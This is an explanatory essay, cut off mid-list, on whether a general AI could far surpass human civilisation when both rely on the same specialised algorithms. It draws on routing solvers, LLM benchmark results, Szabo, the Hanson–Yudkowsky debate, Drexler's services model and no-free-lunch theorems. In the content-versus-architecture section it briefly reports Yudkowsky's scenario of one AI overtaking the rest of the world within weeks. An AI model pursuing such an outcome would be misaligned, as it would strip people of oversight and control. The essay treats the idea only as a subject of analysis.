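# Could general AI far surpass human civilisation if both rely on the same specialised algorithms?

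## The question and the terms it needs

A general artificial intelligence (general AI) is a single system that can do or learn most kinds of intellectual work, including choosing and building tools. A specialised algorithm is a procedure designed for one class of problem, such as sorting a list, planning routes or playing chess. Modern civilisation already relies on such algorithms for much of what it does, and a general AI would probably use the same ones instead of working everything out for itself. According to one argument, this limits the AI's lead, because both would leave the hard parts to the same software, which is already about as good as it can get.

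### A city's deliveries

Suppose a company has to plan tomorrow's deliveries for a city. Its vans must leave a depot, visit every customer exactly once and return, without any van exceeding its capacity, and the total travel cost should be as low as possible. Operations researchers have studied this "vehicle routing problem" since 1959. It is NP-hard, so no known method finds the best plan in every case without the computing time growing extremely fast as customers are added. In practice, companies run a solver, a program that searches for very good plans but doesn't guarantee the best one. PyVRP, for example, keeps a pool of candidate plans, combines the promising ones and improves the results with small local changes.

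Before PyVRP can run, somebody has to express the problem as variables and constraints. These must capture, for example, that the bakery wants its flour before six and that the large van does not fit under the railway bridge. Somebody must also choose a suitable method. According to *An Agentic Framework with LLMs for Solving Complex Vehicle Routing Problems* (2025), both jobs have traditionally taken substantial expert effort. The paper's framework gives the work to four cooperating agents built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

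Someone then has to judge the answer, because a route that is optimal on paper can work badly in practice. According to MIT News' *Last-mile routing research challenge awards $175,000 to three winning teams*, drivers often depart from the optimised sequence because they know which roads are hard to get through in bad traffic and where they can park. Amazon valued this knowledge enough to launch a public competition over it in 2021. The *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge Data Set* explains that entrants had to learn from past routes how to plan new ones that reflect what experienced drivers know.

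So the task has a part that calls for general reasoning (stating the problem, choosing a method, judging the result) and a part that a specialised algorithm does. The choice of algorithm can greatly affect the result. *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (Xiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares PyVRP with a method, first tested on models such as GPT-4, in which the language model writes out the routes itself. The model's routes cost 21.9% more than PyVRP's with 20 customers and 55.6% more with 200. With 500, the method produced no valid plan. Language models did far better when they wrote a program and revised it based on its performance. In one such set-up, the resulting routes cost between 3.5% and 5.1% more than PyVRP's at every size. This makes the division between the two parts less clear, because a general system that can write a decent solver does not need an existing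 one.

*OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the division of labour more directly. The researchers gave the model DeepSeek-V3.2 travelling salesman problems (one vehicle, one round trip, shortest total distance) and counted an answer as correct if it came within 0.1% of the optimum. On the hard cases, the model was right 2% of the time when it reasoned in text alone, 44% when it could also run Python calculations but not use a solver, and 80% when it formulated the problem for a solver.

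To find out what went wrong in the remaining cases, Chen and colleagues made the problem descriptions harder to read, but accuracy barely changed. When they added simple conditions, such as requiring the tour to use exactly one of two named roads, accuracy dropped clearly, although the conditions made the problems no harder mathematically. The model was leaving conditions out of the formulation, so the solver could not take them into account. DeepSeek-V3.2 dates from late 2025, so the percentages are probably out of date, but the distinction between stating a problem and solving it still holds.

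### Which comparison is at issue

The definition of general AI above specifies the range of a system's abilities but not their level, which other writers include. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human and "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for one with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks. It also allows a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, which matters when comparing AI with a whole society.

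Collective human capability is what all people can achieve together, using their institutions, stored knowledge and existing tools. *From AGI to ASI* describes a related idea, the best that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from all of humanity could hypothetically achieve. Actual civilisation coordinates much less well than this idealised group, but it does have laboratories, ports, databases and route planners.

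People who argue about whether AI will "surpass humans" are often making different comparisons.

**AI against one person.** This is the easiest contest for a machine to win, but winning it would tell us little about whether the machine could surpass civilisation. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water while Bob orders drinks from across the ocean, and hardly any of his advantage comes from his own intelligence. The essay also cites the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years even with John von Neumann among them. A machine somewhat cleverer than any one person is still far from matching a project of that size.

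When AI is compared with people who lack tools, its lead can look enormous but mean very little. AI Impacts observes that an AI artist would have worked much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who had image generators. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human level" is an ill-defined yardstick, partly because people differ too much in the tools they have.

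Only the comparison of **AI with tools against civilisation with tools** bears on the question. In the delivery example, a general AI and a logistics firm both use PyVRP, so any lead has to come from something other than the solver. The jump from 2% to 80% in the *OPT-Engine* tests measures how much a solver helps a language model, not how far a language model with a solver would outperform a firm that has the same one.

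### The bottleneck argument

The claim that shared algorithms cap the AI's advantage rests on five premises:

1. Specialised algorithms deliver much of civilisation's capability.
2. A general reasoner cannot outdo them at their own tasks.
3. They are close to the best possible.
4. People have them too.
5. The rest of the work can add only a bounded advantage.

If all five hold, a general AI cannot far surpass civilisation, however well it reasons. An older, related argument is that specialised machines would outcompete any general one in the marketplace. The bottleneck argument is more careful because it assumes that the general AI will use the specialised machines.

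Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. Premise 2 is about reasoning through a task instead of using the tool, and the failed attempt to write out routes for 500 customers is the kind of evidence that supports it. Premise 3 is that there is little headroom for building a better tool, where headroom is the gap between the best known algorithm for a task and the best possible one. The best support for premise 3 would be a lower bound, which is a proof that no algorithm of a stated kind can do the task in fewer than a given number of steps. Somebody could fully accept premise 2 and still expect a general AI to design far better solvers and then call them like any other software.

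In that case, premise 4 is also harder to defend. Anyone can download PyVRP today, but a solver that an AI develops next year belongs to whoever runs the AI, and they may not share it.

The argument depends heavily on premise 5, which has the least mathematics behind it. "Bounded" also has to mean bounded by something fairly small, since a thousandfold advantage is bounded too. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives reasons for and against expecting a small bound. On one side, differences in skill compound. A worker whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary, and who takes twice as long over each step, needs four times as long overall, and a large project has many more than two layers where such differences multiply. On the other side, equipment can limit what skill achieves, as when a skilled crane operator can work no faster than the crane moves.

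*Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out a similar argument as a chain of premises and rejects it. On that argument, most tasks an intelligent agent faces are computationally hard, so anyone can solve only small cases of them. The best agent therefore solves slightly larger cases than its rivals, gains slightly more from doing so and has little effect in the long run. The bottleneck argument requires instead that the shared tools have little room for improvement, for whatever reason, and that they account for most of the result. This can be true even when the tasks are easy. Sorting is easy, for example, and premise 3 is most plausible there because the standard methods leave little to gain.

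### How computer scientists measure an algorithm

Judging whether an algorithm is close to the best possible requires a measure that does not depend on which computer runs it. The usual measure is the number of elementary steps as a function of the problem's size, *n*, such as the number of customers or entries in a list. Reading a list once takes about *n* steps. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, takes about *n* log *n*. Comparing every customer with every other takes on the order of *n*², and trying every possible selection from *n* parcels takes 2ⁿ.

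| *n* | *n* log₂ *n* | *n*² | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 282 | 2,500 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 664 | 10,000 | about 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 9,966 | 1,000,000 | about 10³⁰¹ |

A computer that performs a billion steps a second would take about 13 days to complete the steps in the 2ⁿ column for 50 parcels, and about 40 trillion years for 100 parcels.

Big-O notation describes this growth, ignoring constant factors and lower-order terms. An algorithm runs in O(*n*²) time if there are constants *c* and *n*₀ such that it never takes more than *c* · *n*² steps on an input of size *n*₀ or larger. For example, an algorithm that takes 3*n*² + 50*n* steps runs in O(*n*²) time because 50*n* is at most *n*² once *n* reaches 50, which makes the total at most 4*n*². Here *c* = 4 and *n*₀ = 50.

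Big-O notation omits the constant factor in an algorithm's running time, which better code and faster chips can reduce. *Complexity no Bar to AI* puts the gains available from careful optimisation and specialised hardware at several orders of magnitude, enough to matter when comparing two agents. The benefit depends on how quickly the running time grows with the size of the problem. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster can handle a list several hundred times as long with an *n* log *n* method, a problem about 32 times as large with an *n*² method, and only about ten more items with a 2ⁿ method. Two agents whose algorithms have the same big-O can therefore perform very differently in practice, but when running time grows steeply, even much faster hardware can add little to the size of problem an agent can solve.

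Big-O statements about hard problems also usually concern finding an exact answer in the worst case, but users often need neither an exact answer nor a worst-case guarantee. For the travelling salesman problem, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world by 2007 that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. In the *OPT-Engine* tests, when DeepSeek-V3.2 had no solver and there were few cities, it listed the possible tours and picked the shortest. With more cities, it also settled for approximate answers, using rules of thumb such as going to the nearest city next, and the quality of its answers fell.

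### What would count as far surpassing

An AI could outdo civilisation by doing the same work faster, more cheaply or better, or by doing something that was impossible before. A large gain in one of these can come with no gain in another. In the tests by Xiu and colleagues, PyVRP took about 38 minutes to plan routes for 500 customers. A system that reached an equally good plan in one second would be over two thousand times faster. It could also redraw the routes every time a new order came in. If it also cut the cost of planning to almost nothing, small firms that now plan by hand would start using it.

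A ceiling on performance matters most for the term "better". If today's plan costs 1% more than the best possible plan, no intelligence can save more than about 1%. AI Impacts makes the same point about forks, which may already be 95% as good as forks can be. Small margins can still have large consequences where people compete. *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses chess ratings to estimate that a leading program of 2016 would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak in a single game, but would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, a shipping company that is only slightly better at routing may take its rivals' customers, because shaving the last 1 or 2% off its routes matters when its profit margin is only a few per cent.

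New abilities are the hardest to measure and probably matter most. A modest gain in skill can make a previously unachievable task straightforward, as Second Thoughts notes about successive language models, and no ratio describes that change. The bottleneck argument also applies least to new abilities, because premise 3 compares existing algorithms with the best possible ones for the same tasks. It doesn't cover problems for which nobody has yet written an algorithm, or which nobody has thought to pose.

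## The case that specialised programs beat general ones

In his 2011 essay "The Singularity", Nick Szabo, the computer scientist and legal scholar who devised the "smart contract", discussed the older argument, that specialised machines would outcompete any general one. The title refers to a supposed period in which machines improve themselves so quickly that nobody can predict what follows.

### Szabo's argument

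Szabo agreed that computers help to make better computers, as compilers and circuit-design software have done for decades, but he doubted that "intelligence in general" had been growing. Machines took over human abilities one operation at a time: arithmetic with mechanical calculators, Boolean logic with vacuum tubes, accounting and linear algebra with the mainframes of the 1950s and 60s, then typesetting. Each operation had its own period of explosive growth. In 1900, mental arithmetic was one of the main signs of intelligence. Machines now do quadrillions of sums for every one that a person does in their head, and people rarely think about it.

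The economic half of the argument is about the division of labour. Modern economies depend on extreme specialisation, and Szabo expected machines to follow the same pattern, each brilliant at one job and hopeless at the rest. Even if a general intelligence were possible, specialised machines would beat it in the marketplace, and it would not be close. Szabo later summarised the view as a matter of basic economics and basic computer science, both of which make specialised algorithms far superior in most cases. (The computer science has a formal counterpart in the "no-free-lunch" theorems, on which no search method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems.)

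Szabo also had a more practical reason for doubt, which came from working with evolutionary algorithms. These programs generate many candidate solutions, keep the best and vary them. They usually need an accurate simulation to score the candidates. By Szabo's count, John Koza's twenty or so years of work on genetic programming had produced about twenty useful inventions, largely in electronic circuits, which are easy to simulate. Szabo therefore expected large gains where simulations are good and small ones elsewhere.

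Szabo's history is accurate, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. Calculators beat people at arithmetic, and people still decided which calculations were worth doing. That job became more valuable as arithmetic became easier. A general reasoner can likewise be worse than specialised machines at each of their tasks and still decide how to use them.

The analogy with human labour is also weak. People specialise partly because training takes years and life is short, so hardly anyone is both a surgeon and a structural engineer. A program can have both skills, and copying it takes almost no effort.

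According to *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), general models use more energy and memory, respond more slowly and depend on central infrastructure. The paper proposes choosing the model with the highest value of *P* / (*E* + λ*C*), where *P* is performance in the field concerned, *E* is energy use, *C* is economic cost and λ sets how heavily cost counts. Suppose a specialist scores 90 with a denominator of 1, while a generalist scores 95 with a denominator of 10. The specialist wins by 90 to 9.5. But the formula builds in much of that result, because it treats a tenfold cut in the denominator as worth a tenfold gain in performance. A shipping company with thin margins might sensibly pay more for the generalist's extra five points.

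*Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a small test of the market claim. AI agents bid in auctions for the chance to work on financial questions, and the researchers added a generalist with access to all four available tools. As Szabo would expect, the generalist did not take over. Its instructions became broad and cautious as they evolved during the experiment, and agents tuned to narrower jobs often outbid it. However, the winners were specialists because of their instructions and tools, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a general technology could supply the specialists.

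### The economy as a general process

In a 2012 thread on the forum LessWrong, *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, one commenter replied to Szabo's summary by arguing that the human economy is itself a general process. It contains all the specialised algorithms that people have ever built, and it can do whatever they can do. So a general process that beats every specialised one already exists, at least when there are enough different kinds of problem to spread its costs over.

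The commenter then proposed a thought experiment about the part of the economy's work that still happens only in human thinking and communication. Suppose somebody identifies this part and writes software to do it, using all the engineering insight they have. Suppose also that the software gets enough money and training to get past its early mistakes, and that it directs a share of the economy. Would that share do better or worse than the share that people direct?

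If it does better, a general algorithm has beaten the specialised ones, and Szabo can argue only that nobody is likely to build it soon. If it does worse even in the long run, Szabo would have to explain what holds software back compared with brains, given that engineers have generally found software much easier to improve.

The reply works against the claim as Szabo put it. Szabo could answer that the economy is general only because it consists of specialists who trade with each other. That is a fair objection to the idea of a single all-purpose mind, but the thought experiment doesn't depend on one. In it, AI replaces whatever people contribute, whether that takes one person or millions.

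Two premises of the bottleneck argument still hold under this reply. Specialised algorithms do the detailed work in both shares of the economy (premise 1), and nothing stops both sides from using the same ones (premise 4). The AI's advantage therefore has to come from directing the work, and the thought experiment doesn't show how large that advantage would be. Even a small advantage might matter if it compounds. If the AI's share grows by 5% a year and the human share by 3%, the ratio between them doubles about every 36 years, or in under 11 years if the AI's share grows by 10%. This assumes that people cannot copy what the AI learns.

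### Content or architecture

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute debated on Hanson's blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. A central issue was whether a leader's discoveries spread. They distinguished the *content* of a mind, its many particular pieces of knowledge and skill, from its *architecture*, the general design with which it learns and thinks. Yudkowsky thought a few powerful insights into architecture could take one AI from knowing almost nothing to overtaking the rest of the world within weeks.

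Hanson thought such insights were rare. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after the live debate, he cites research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. He also cites the AI pioneer Douglas Lenat, who concluded from building Eurisko, an early self-improving program, that the main obstacle was the program's lack of knowledge. In AI Impacts' later *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues similarly that intelligence consists of many tools that are not fully general, and that most of the value lies in the more specific ones.

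Hanson's argument resembles Szabo's, but his conclusion is very different. He expected superintelligences to exist, with abilities that came mainly from enormous content and computing power. He denied only that one small team would reach superintelligence far ahead of everyone else. One can accept everything Hanson said about content and still expect AI systems collectively to far surpass human civilisation.

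Much of the dispute was about why humans dominate chimpanzees. Yudkowsky took this dominance as a sign that better brain design brings enormous gains. Hanson credited culture, arguing that once language let people accumulate each other's insights, small differences in ability became huge differences in results. If so, the gain came from crossing a threshold, which can happen only once.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) accepts that there may have been such thresholds but doubts that humans are most of the way over them. People cannot transfer a complete skill from one head to another, make a thousand copies of Einstein, or give themselves new ways of representing a problem. Someone unable to grasp linear algebra could in principle simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand, with endless paper and patience, and still not understand the algebra they had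 written down.

The essay centres on the return on using intelligence to improve intelligence. Yudkowsky compares this return to *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron sets off in a nuclear pile. If each unit of improvement makes possible *k* further units, and *k* is below 1, the total is 1 / (1 − *k*) units, so a *k* of 0.5 gives 2 units and a *k* of 0.9 gives 10. At 1 or above, growth does not level off. The bottleneck argument needs *k* to be well below 1, because even a *k* of 0.9 allows a tenfold improvement. Yudkowsky thought *k* would be far above 1, partly because human evolution shows no sign that each step up in intelligence took much longer than the last. He guessed that Hanson's position amounted to a *k* slightly above 1 for the world economy as a whole.

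Yudkowsky also asks why, if knowledge leads to more knowledge, the leading country doesn't pull further ahead every year. Other countries can keep up because knowledge crosses borders. China could import what others had discovered, and was growing at about 8% a year while Australia grew at 3%. Chimpanzees could not acquire human genes, so they fell further behind. Whether one AI project pulls far ahead therefore depends a lot on whether projects can trade what their systems learn. Yudkowsky expected systems to differ too much for that, but he partly conceded Hanson's point because chess programs had improved faster once their developers shared code.

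Even if AIs do trade, people may be left out, because nobody can install a new way of thinking in a human brain the way they can install a new route planner on a computer. So Premise 4 is much more plausible for specialised algorithms than for improvements to the general reasoner.

Language models have since supported parts of both views. They depend on vast amounts of content, as Hanson would have predicted. But in 2008 he expected AI to use Cyc, Lenat's hand-built database of common sense, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Instead, language models acquired their content by applying a fairly simple, general learning method to ordinary writing.

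### Services instead of a single mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler describes future AI as a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task such as translation or design. Together they could be superintelligent and cover almost every task, including developing new services, without any one of them being general. In the delivery example, one service would turn the company's wishes into constraints, a solver would plan the routes, and a development service would write a better solver when the old one became too slow.

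If Drexler is right, the success of specialised machines doesn't imply that AI's advantage is limited, because a collection of them can do far more than any one of them. Drexler expects progress to accelerate, since AI research itself consists of tasks that AI services can take over. Whether such a collection counts as one general AI depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, but that choice doesn't change how the collection compares with civilisation.

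Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model at length with Drexler, wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that the ideas were important but that he was sceptical of many of the conclusions. A common objection is that dividing work among separate services leaves useful information unused. For example, a solver given only the constraint "flour before six" has to obey it, while a system that also knows why the bakery wants its flour early might suggest delivering the evening before, so that one fewer van is needed.

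*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* instead criticises Drexler's report for giving the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. The report did not discuss foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. Later events have strengthened this criticism. According to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), adapting a general model to a narrow field is fairly easy, while broadening a narrow model often makes it lose the abilities it had. Drexler has since accepted that language models weaken the case against single general systems, though he still sees them working mostly in specialised roles.

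This complicates Szabo's argument. The cheapest way to get a specialised language tool is now often to start from a general model, which makes the general model more a step in producing the tool than a competitor to it. That doesn't show the same is true of route solvers or sorting routines, which never needed a language model.

### One general method or many narrow ones

How much a general AI gains from becoming smarter depends partly on what general intelligence consists of. In the 2014 post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong asked whether generalists might be weak. He imagined minds with scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and defined a mind's power as the product of the three. If minds with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all take the same effort to build, their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised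 mind gives the most power for that effort.

The result then depends on how well specialists combine. Armstrong supposed that they might combine badly, so that joining (100, 5, 5) to (5, 100, 5) would yield only (21, 21, 5). That has a power of 2,205, less than either specialist alone. If the combination kept each specialist's best score, it would be (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. Ordinary software is much closer to the second case, since a language model can call a solver without making the solver any worse.

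Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected in the comments that if specialised minds were so much better, evolution should have produced separate species for separate trades. Instead it produced humans, who can train as chemical engineers or programmers. Armstrong replied that most animals have very specialised minds, and that a little general understanding may help a great deal. Another commenter suggested that general intelligence might be a "skill acquisition module", which has no great ability of its own but can produce specialised modules for particular fields.

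*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* distinguishes two hypotheses. The *compact* hypothesis is that single methods can work efficiently across all real-world problems. The *ensemble* hypothesis is that general intelligence works by selecting, generating and combining many narrow methods.

The returns to improving a mind depend heavily on whether its intelligence is compact or an ensemble. In a compact mind that works in a thousand fields, one better method of prediction helps in all of them, while the same effort in an ensemble may help in only one. The essay concludes that progress would be much slower if intelligence is an ensemble, and that strongly superhuman intelligence might never be worth paying for. The most pessimistic part of that conclusion relies on returns that shrink exponentially, which the essay derives for uses of prediction that resemble betting but does not claim for all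 fields.

The case for specialised programs draws its evidence mostly from the brain. Damage to one region can leave people unable to tell faces apart while they still recognise other objects. Babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones at six months, but by nine months they have become worse at distinguishing monkey faces. In people born blind, however, the visual area takes on other work, such as reading braille, which suggests an underlying ability to learn that is more general. Evolution may also have missed a compact design that engineers could find.

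One commenter proposed a third possibility, a mind that needs special methods for each kind of task but can create them itself. Anything that made it better at creating methods would then help wherever it had something new to learn. The essay's author accepted this as the intended meaning of "ensemble", but expected such an improvement to speed up learning in new fields without increasing accuracy in old ones. Another reader asked why an AI couldn't learn all the fields, since it can run many copies at once. That seems to me the strongest objection to treating the ensemble hypothesis as a limit on how capable AI can become.

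A thousand separate courses of study are much less of a barrier for software that can take them all at once than for a person.

### Adaptability as the goal

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, is the most recent defence of specialisation. They argue that even humans are not general. People call Magnus Carlsen brilliant at chess because they compare him with other people, but an ordinary computer can run a program that plays far better. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had objected that a brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

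Their main argument is that a system spreading a fixed amount of energy over an unlimited number of tasks has almost none left for each. Training a model on several tasks at once can also make it worse at some of them, when the tasks require conflicting changes to its internal settings. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded by concentrating on that one problem. They expect that an AI that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry will not match a specialist at either job.

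The case for specialised programs has an important exception, which is a general system that specialises internally, for example by sending different queries to different parts of the model. Many large models already work this way. The energy argument is also weaker than it looks, because the number of useful tasks is finite and many of them share enough structure that learning one helps with another.

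Instead of general AI, Goldfeder and colleagues want a system that can learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. Such a system would still count as a general AI in the sense used here. Their paper is therefore a case against using one undivided method for everything, and it gives little support to the idea that AI's advantage over civilisation must be small.

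### What each view predicts

| View | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Szabo | Buyers prefer machines built for one job, and progress is fast mainly where simulations are accurate | General systems take over markets that specialised ones held |
| Hanson | Many teams contribute small advances, and no team stays far ahead | One insight gives one team a lasting and growing lead |
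| Yudkowsky | Better general methods bring large gains in many fields, and each gain speeds up the next | Each round of self-improvement yields less than the one before |
| Drexler | Collections of narrow services can do whatever a single agent can, including developing new services | Merging the services into one system brings large gains |
| Compact intelligence | Improvement in one field carries over to fields the system never trained on | Gains stay in the field where they arose |
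| Ensemble intelligence | Systems may learn new fields faster, but old skills improve only one at a time | One change improves performance across unrelated fields |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | With equal resources, a specialist beats a generalist at the specialist's own task | A generalist without internal specialisation matches it |

Several of these predictions can come true together. A general AI might lose to PyVRP at planning routes, as Szabo and Goldfeder et al. would expect, and then write a better solver than PyVRP, as Drexler would expect. Only writing the better solver would count against the bottleneck argument.

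## What theory proves about general and specialised methods

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), Wolpert and Macready proved the formal counterpart of Szabo's view for "black-box" search, where the only information about a problem comes from trying candidate solutions one at a time and learning their values. Averaged over all possible problems, moving towards better values finds the highest one no sooner than moving towards worse values or picking candidates at random, as long as no method tries the same candidate twice.

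### A case small enough to write out

Suppose there are two candidates, A and B, each worth either 0 or 1, and the searcher wants the highest value available. That makes four possible problems. One method looks at A first and the other looks at B first. The table gives the number of looks each method needs to see the highest value.

| Value of A | Value of B | Looks needed, A first | Looks needed, B first |
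|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | **Average** | **1.25** | **1.25** |

Looking at B first saves a look in the second row and wastes one in the third. No cleverer method can do better. After the searcher sees A, two problems remain possible. B is worth 0 in one and 1 in the other, so A's value gives no information about B's. The same is true with a million candidates if every problem is equally likely, because the values seen so far are compatible with every combination of values for the rest.

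The theorems measure a method by how many different candidates it examines, not by how long it runs. They don't cover methods such as branch and bound, which rule out whole groups of solutions by examining incomplete ones. A route planner with a table of distances has much more information about its problem than a black-box searcher does, so the theorems don't apply to a lot of ordinary software.

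### Why shared structure changes the result

Now suppose that B is never worth less than A, which removes the third row. Looking at A first takes 4/3 looks on average, while looking at B first always takes one. Looking at B first is now better, but only because one of the four problems never occurs.

In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint describe a later proof that all methods tie on a set of equally likely problems, whatever the measure of performance, if and only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that rearranging a problem's values among the candidates always gives a problem in the set. The three remaining rows are not closed under permutation, because swapping the values of A and B in the second row gives the missing third row.

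Few sets of problems meet this condition. In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint derived a formula for the number that do. With two candidates, 7 of the 15 possible sets meet it, but with the eight candidates formed by three yes-or-no choices, only about 4 in 10⁷⁵ do. This rarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because real problems are not random draws from all possible sets.

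Their other argument is more persuasive. In most practical problems, neighbouring candidates have fairly similar values. Swapping two stops on a delivery route, for example, usually changes its length by a modest amount. Shuffling the lengths at random among all the routes would destroy this pattern. Igel and Toussaint proved that a set of problems is not closed under permutation if it excludes the steepest possible jumps between neighbours. *Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (2025) shows the same for functions that add up terms with two variables each. A route's length is such a function, since it is the sum of the distances between consecutive stops.

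Wolpert and Macready stress that even when problems have structure, somebody has to know that structure and build it into the algorithm. In their geometric picture, a method performs well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. Decades of research on the travelling salesman problem have produced methods aligned with the cases that researchers care about. This partly supports Szabo, because much of that work was specific to one problem. But the theorems don't rule out a general system that could align methods with problems itself.

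The more structure fields share, the less of that work a system must repeat for each new one. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that fields share a lot of structure. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Real datasets compress well, whereas almost all possible datasets are random and have no description much shorter than themselves. The researchers took tables of data, such as records of advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged them as images and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The networks learned patterns that held for new data, even though the "images" had no spatial structure.

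Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a program can choose the learning method for each problem, which is commonly thought to require an expert. The program tries many methods on part of the data, checks them on the rest and keeps the best one. They found that this reduces accuracy only slightly, even with a large number of methods.

Simplicity helps less with search than with learning. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) assumed that each extra bit in a problem's shortest description halves its probability, so simple problems are more likely than complex ones. Some search methods then beat others, but the average number of candidates that any method must examine still grows in proportion to the total number, because some problems are simple to describe but hard to solve. Once a problem is known to be a combination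 lock with a million settings, for example, only about 20 more bits are needed to specify the right setting. Yet every method needs about 500,000 tries on average, because a wrong setting gives no hint about the right one.

Their result allows very large differences between methods in practice. For an optimiser with a 100-bit description, the proof guarantees only that it must examine a fraction of the candidates on the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The lock is still a useful example for the bottleneck argument, because it is a kind of task where intelligence helps only in finding a way around the search, such as looking inside the lock.

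### Powerful predictors must be complex

The no-free-lunch theorems concern averages. Shane Legg identified a different kind of limit in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A program "learns" a sequence if, from some point on, it always guesses correctly. Legg asked whether a short program with unlimited data, time and memory could learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity.

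No predictor can succeed on every sequence, because for any predictor we can build a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each digit is the opposite of its guess. For example, one predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses the previous digit. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence begins with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0, and so on. The result is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, a very simple pattern, but the predictor gets every digit wrong.

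A program can generate a sequence that a given predictor always gets wrong by running the predictor and flipping each guess. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, and a predictor that can learn all sequences of complexity up to *n* bits must itself have a complexity of at least about *n* bits. Legg also showed that little more than *n* bits is enough.

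A simple predictor can still learn some complex sequences. One that always guesses 0, for example, can learn a sequence with a very complex beginning if the rest is all zeros. But no simple predictor can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity.

A further result in the same paper makes the theorem much less important in practice. One fixed, short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the first *n* digits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once *n* is large enough. That includes practically every sequence a real computer could produce. After reading *n* digits, the predictor runs all programs of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and uses the first one that matches the digits so far to guess the next. After 50 digits, a single guess can take about 5 × 10³⁰ steps, or about 160 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

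A simple general method of prediction is possible if running time doesn't matter. A fast method is more limited. Flipping its guesses takes almost no extra time, so another program can always produce, almost as quickly, a sequence that the method gets wrong. The same applies to any fixed, computable method of prediction that people use, including one that a whole civilisation carries out together.

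A short learning program can become a complex predictor without contradicting Legg's theorem. Under the theorem, a powerful predictor must contain a lot of information, but people do not have to write that information in by hand. The code that trains a large language model is far shorter than the model, which stores what it has extracted from its training data in billions of numbers. The model therefore contains a great deal of outside information before it is given a new problem.

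Testing also becomes more important than proof. Legg showed that any consistent formal system of mathematics that can express claims about what predictors learn has a complexity threshold, which he put at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system. For any level of complexity above the threshold, nobody can use the system to prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences up to that level. Predictors this general may exist, but their developers would have to find them by experiment.

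### Searching through all programs

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a simple general method, called "universal search", that works on any problem whose answers are quick to check. For example, it is easy to check that a delivery plan obeys the constraints and costs less than €500, but hard to confirm that no cheaper plan exists.

Universal search runs all possible programs side by side, checks their outputs and stops at the first correct answer. An *l*-bit program gets 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, so each extra bit halves its share. If some specialised program of *l* bits would find and check an answer in time *T*, universal search finds one in at most 2ˡ × *T*, even if nobody knows that the program exists.

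The factor 2ˡ depends on the length of the specialised program but not on the size of the problem, so universal search has the same big-O running time as the best specialised program for every problem of this kind.

In practice, the factor is prohibitively large. It is 1,024 for a program of 10 bits. For a program of 100 bits, which is only about a dozen typed characters, it is about 10³⁰, enough to turn one second of work into about 4 × 10²² years.

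Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, removed most of this multiplication. Marcus Hutter's algorithm starts from an exact specification of a problem and does three jobs at once:

- With 10% of its time, it goes through all possible mathematical proofs, looking for ones which show that some program solves the problem within a certain time.
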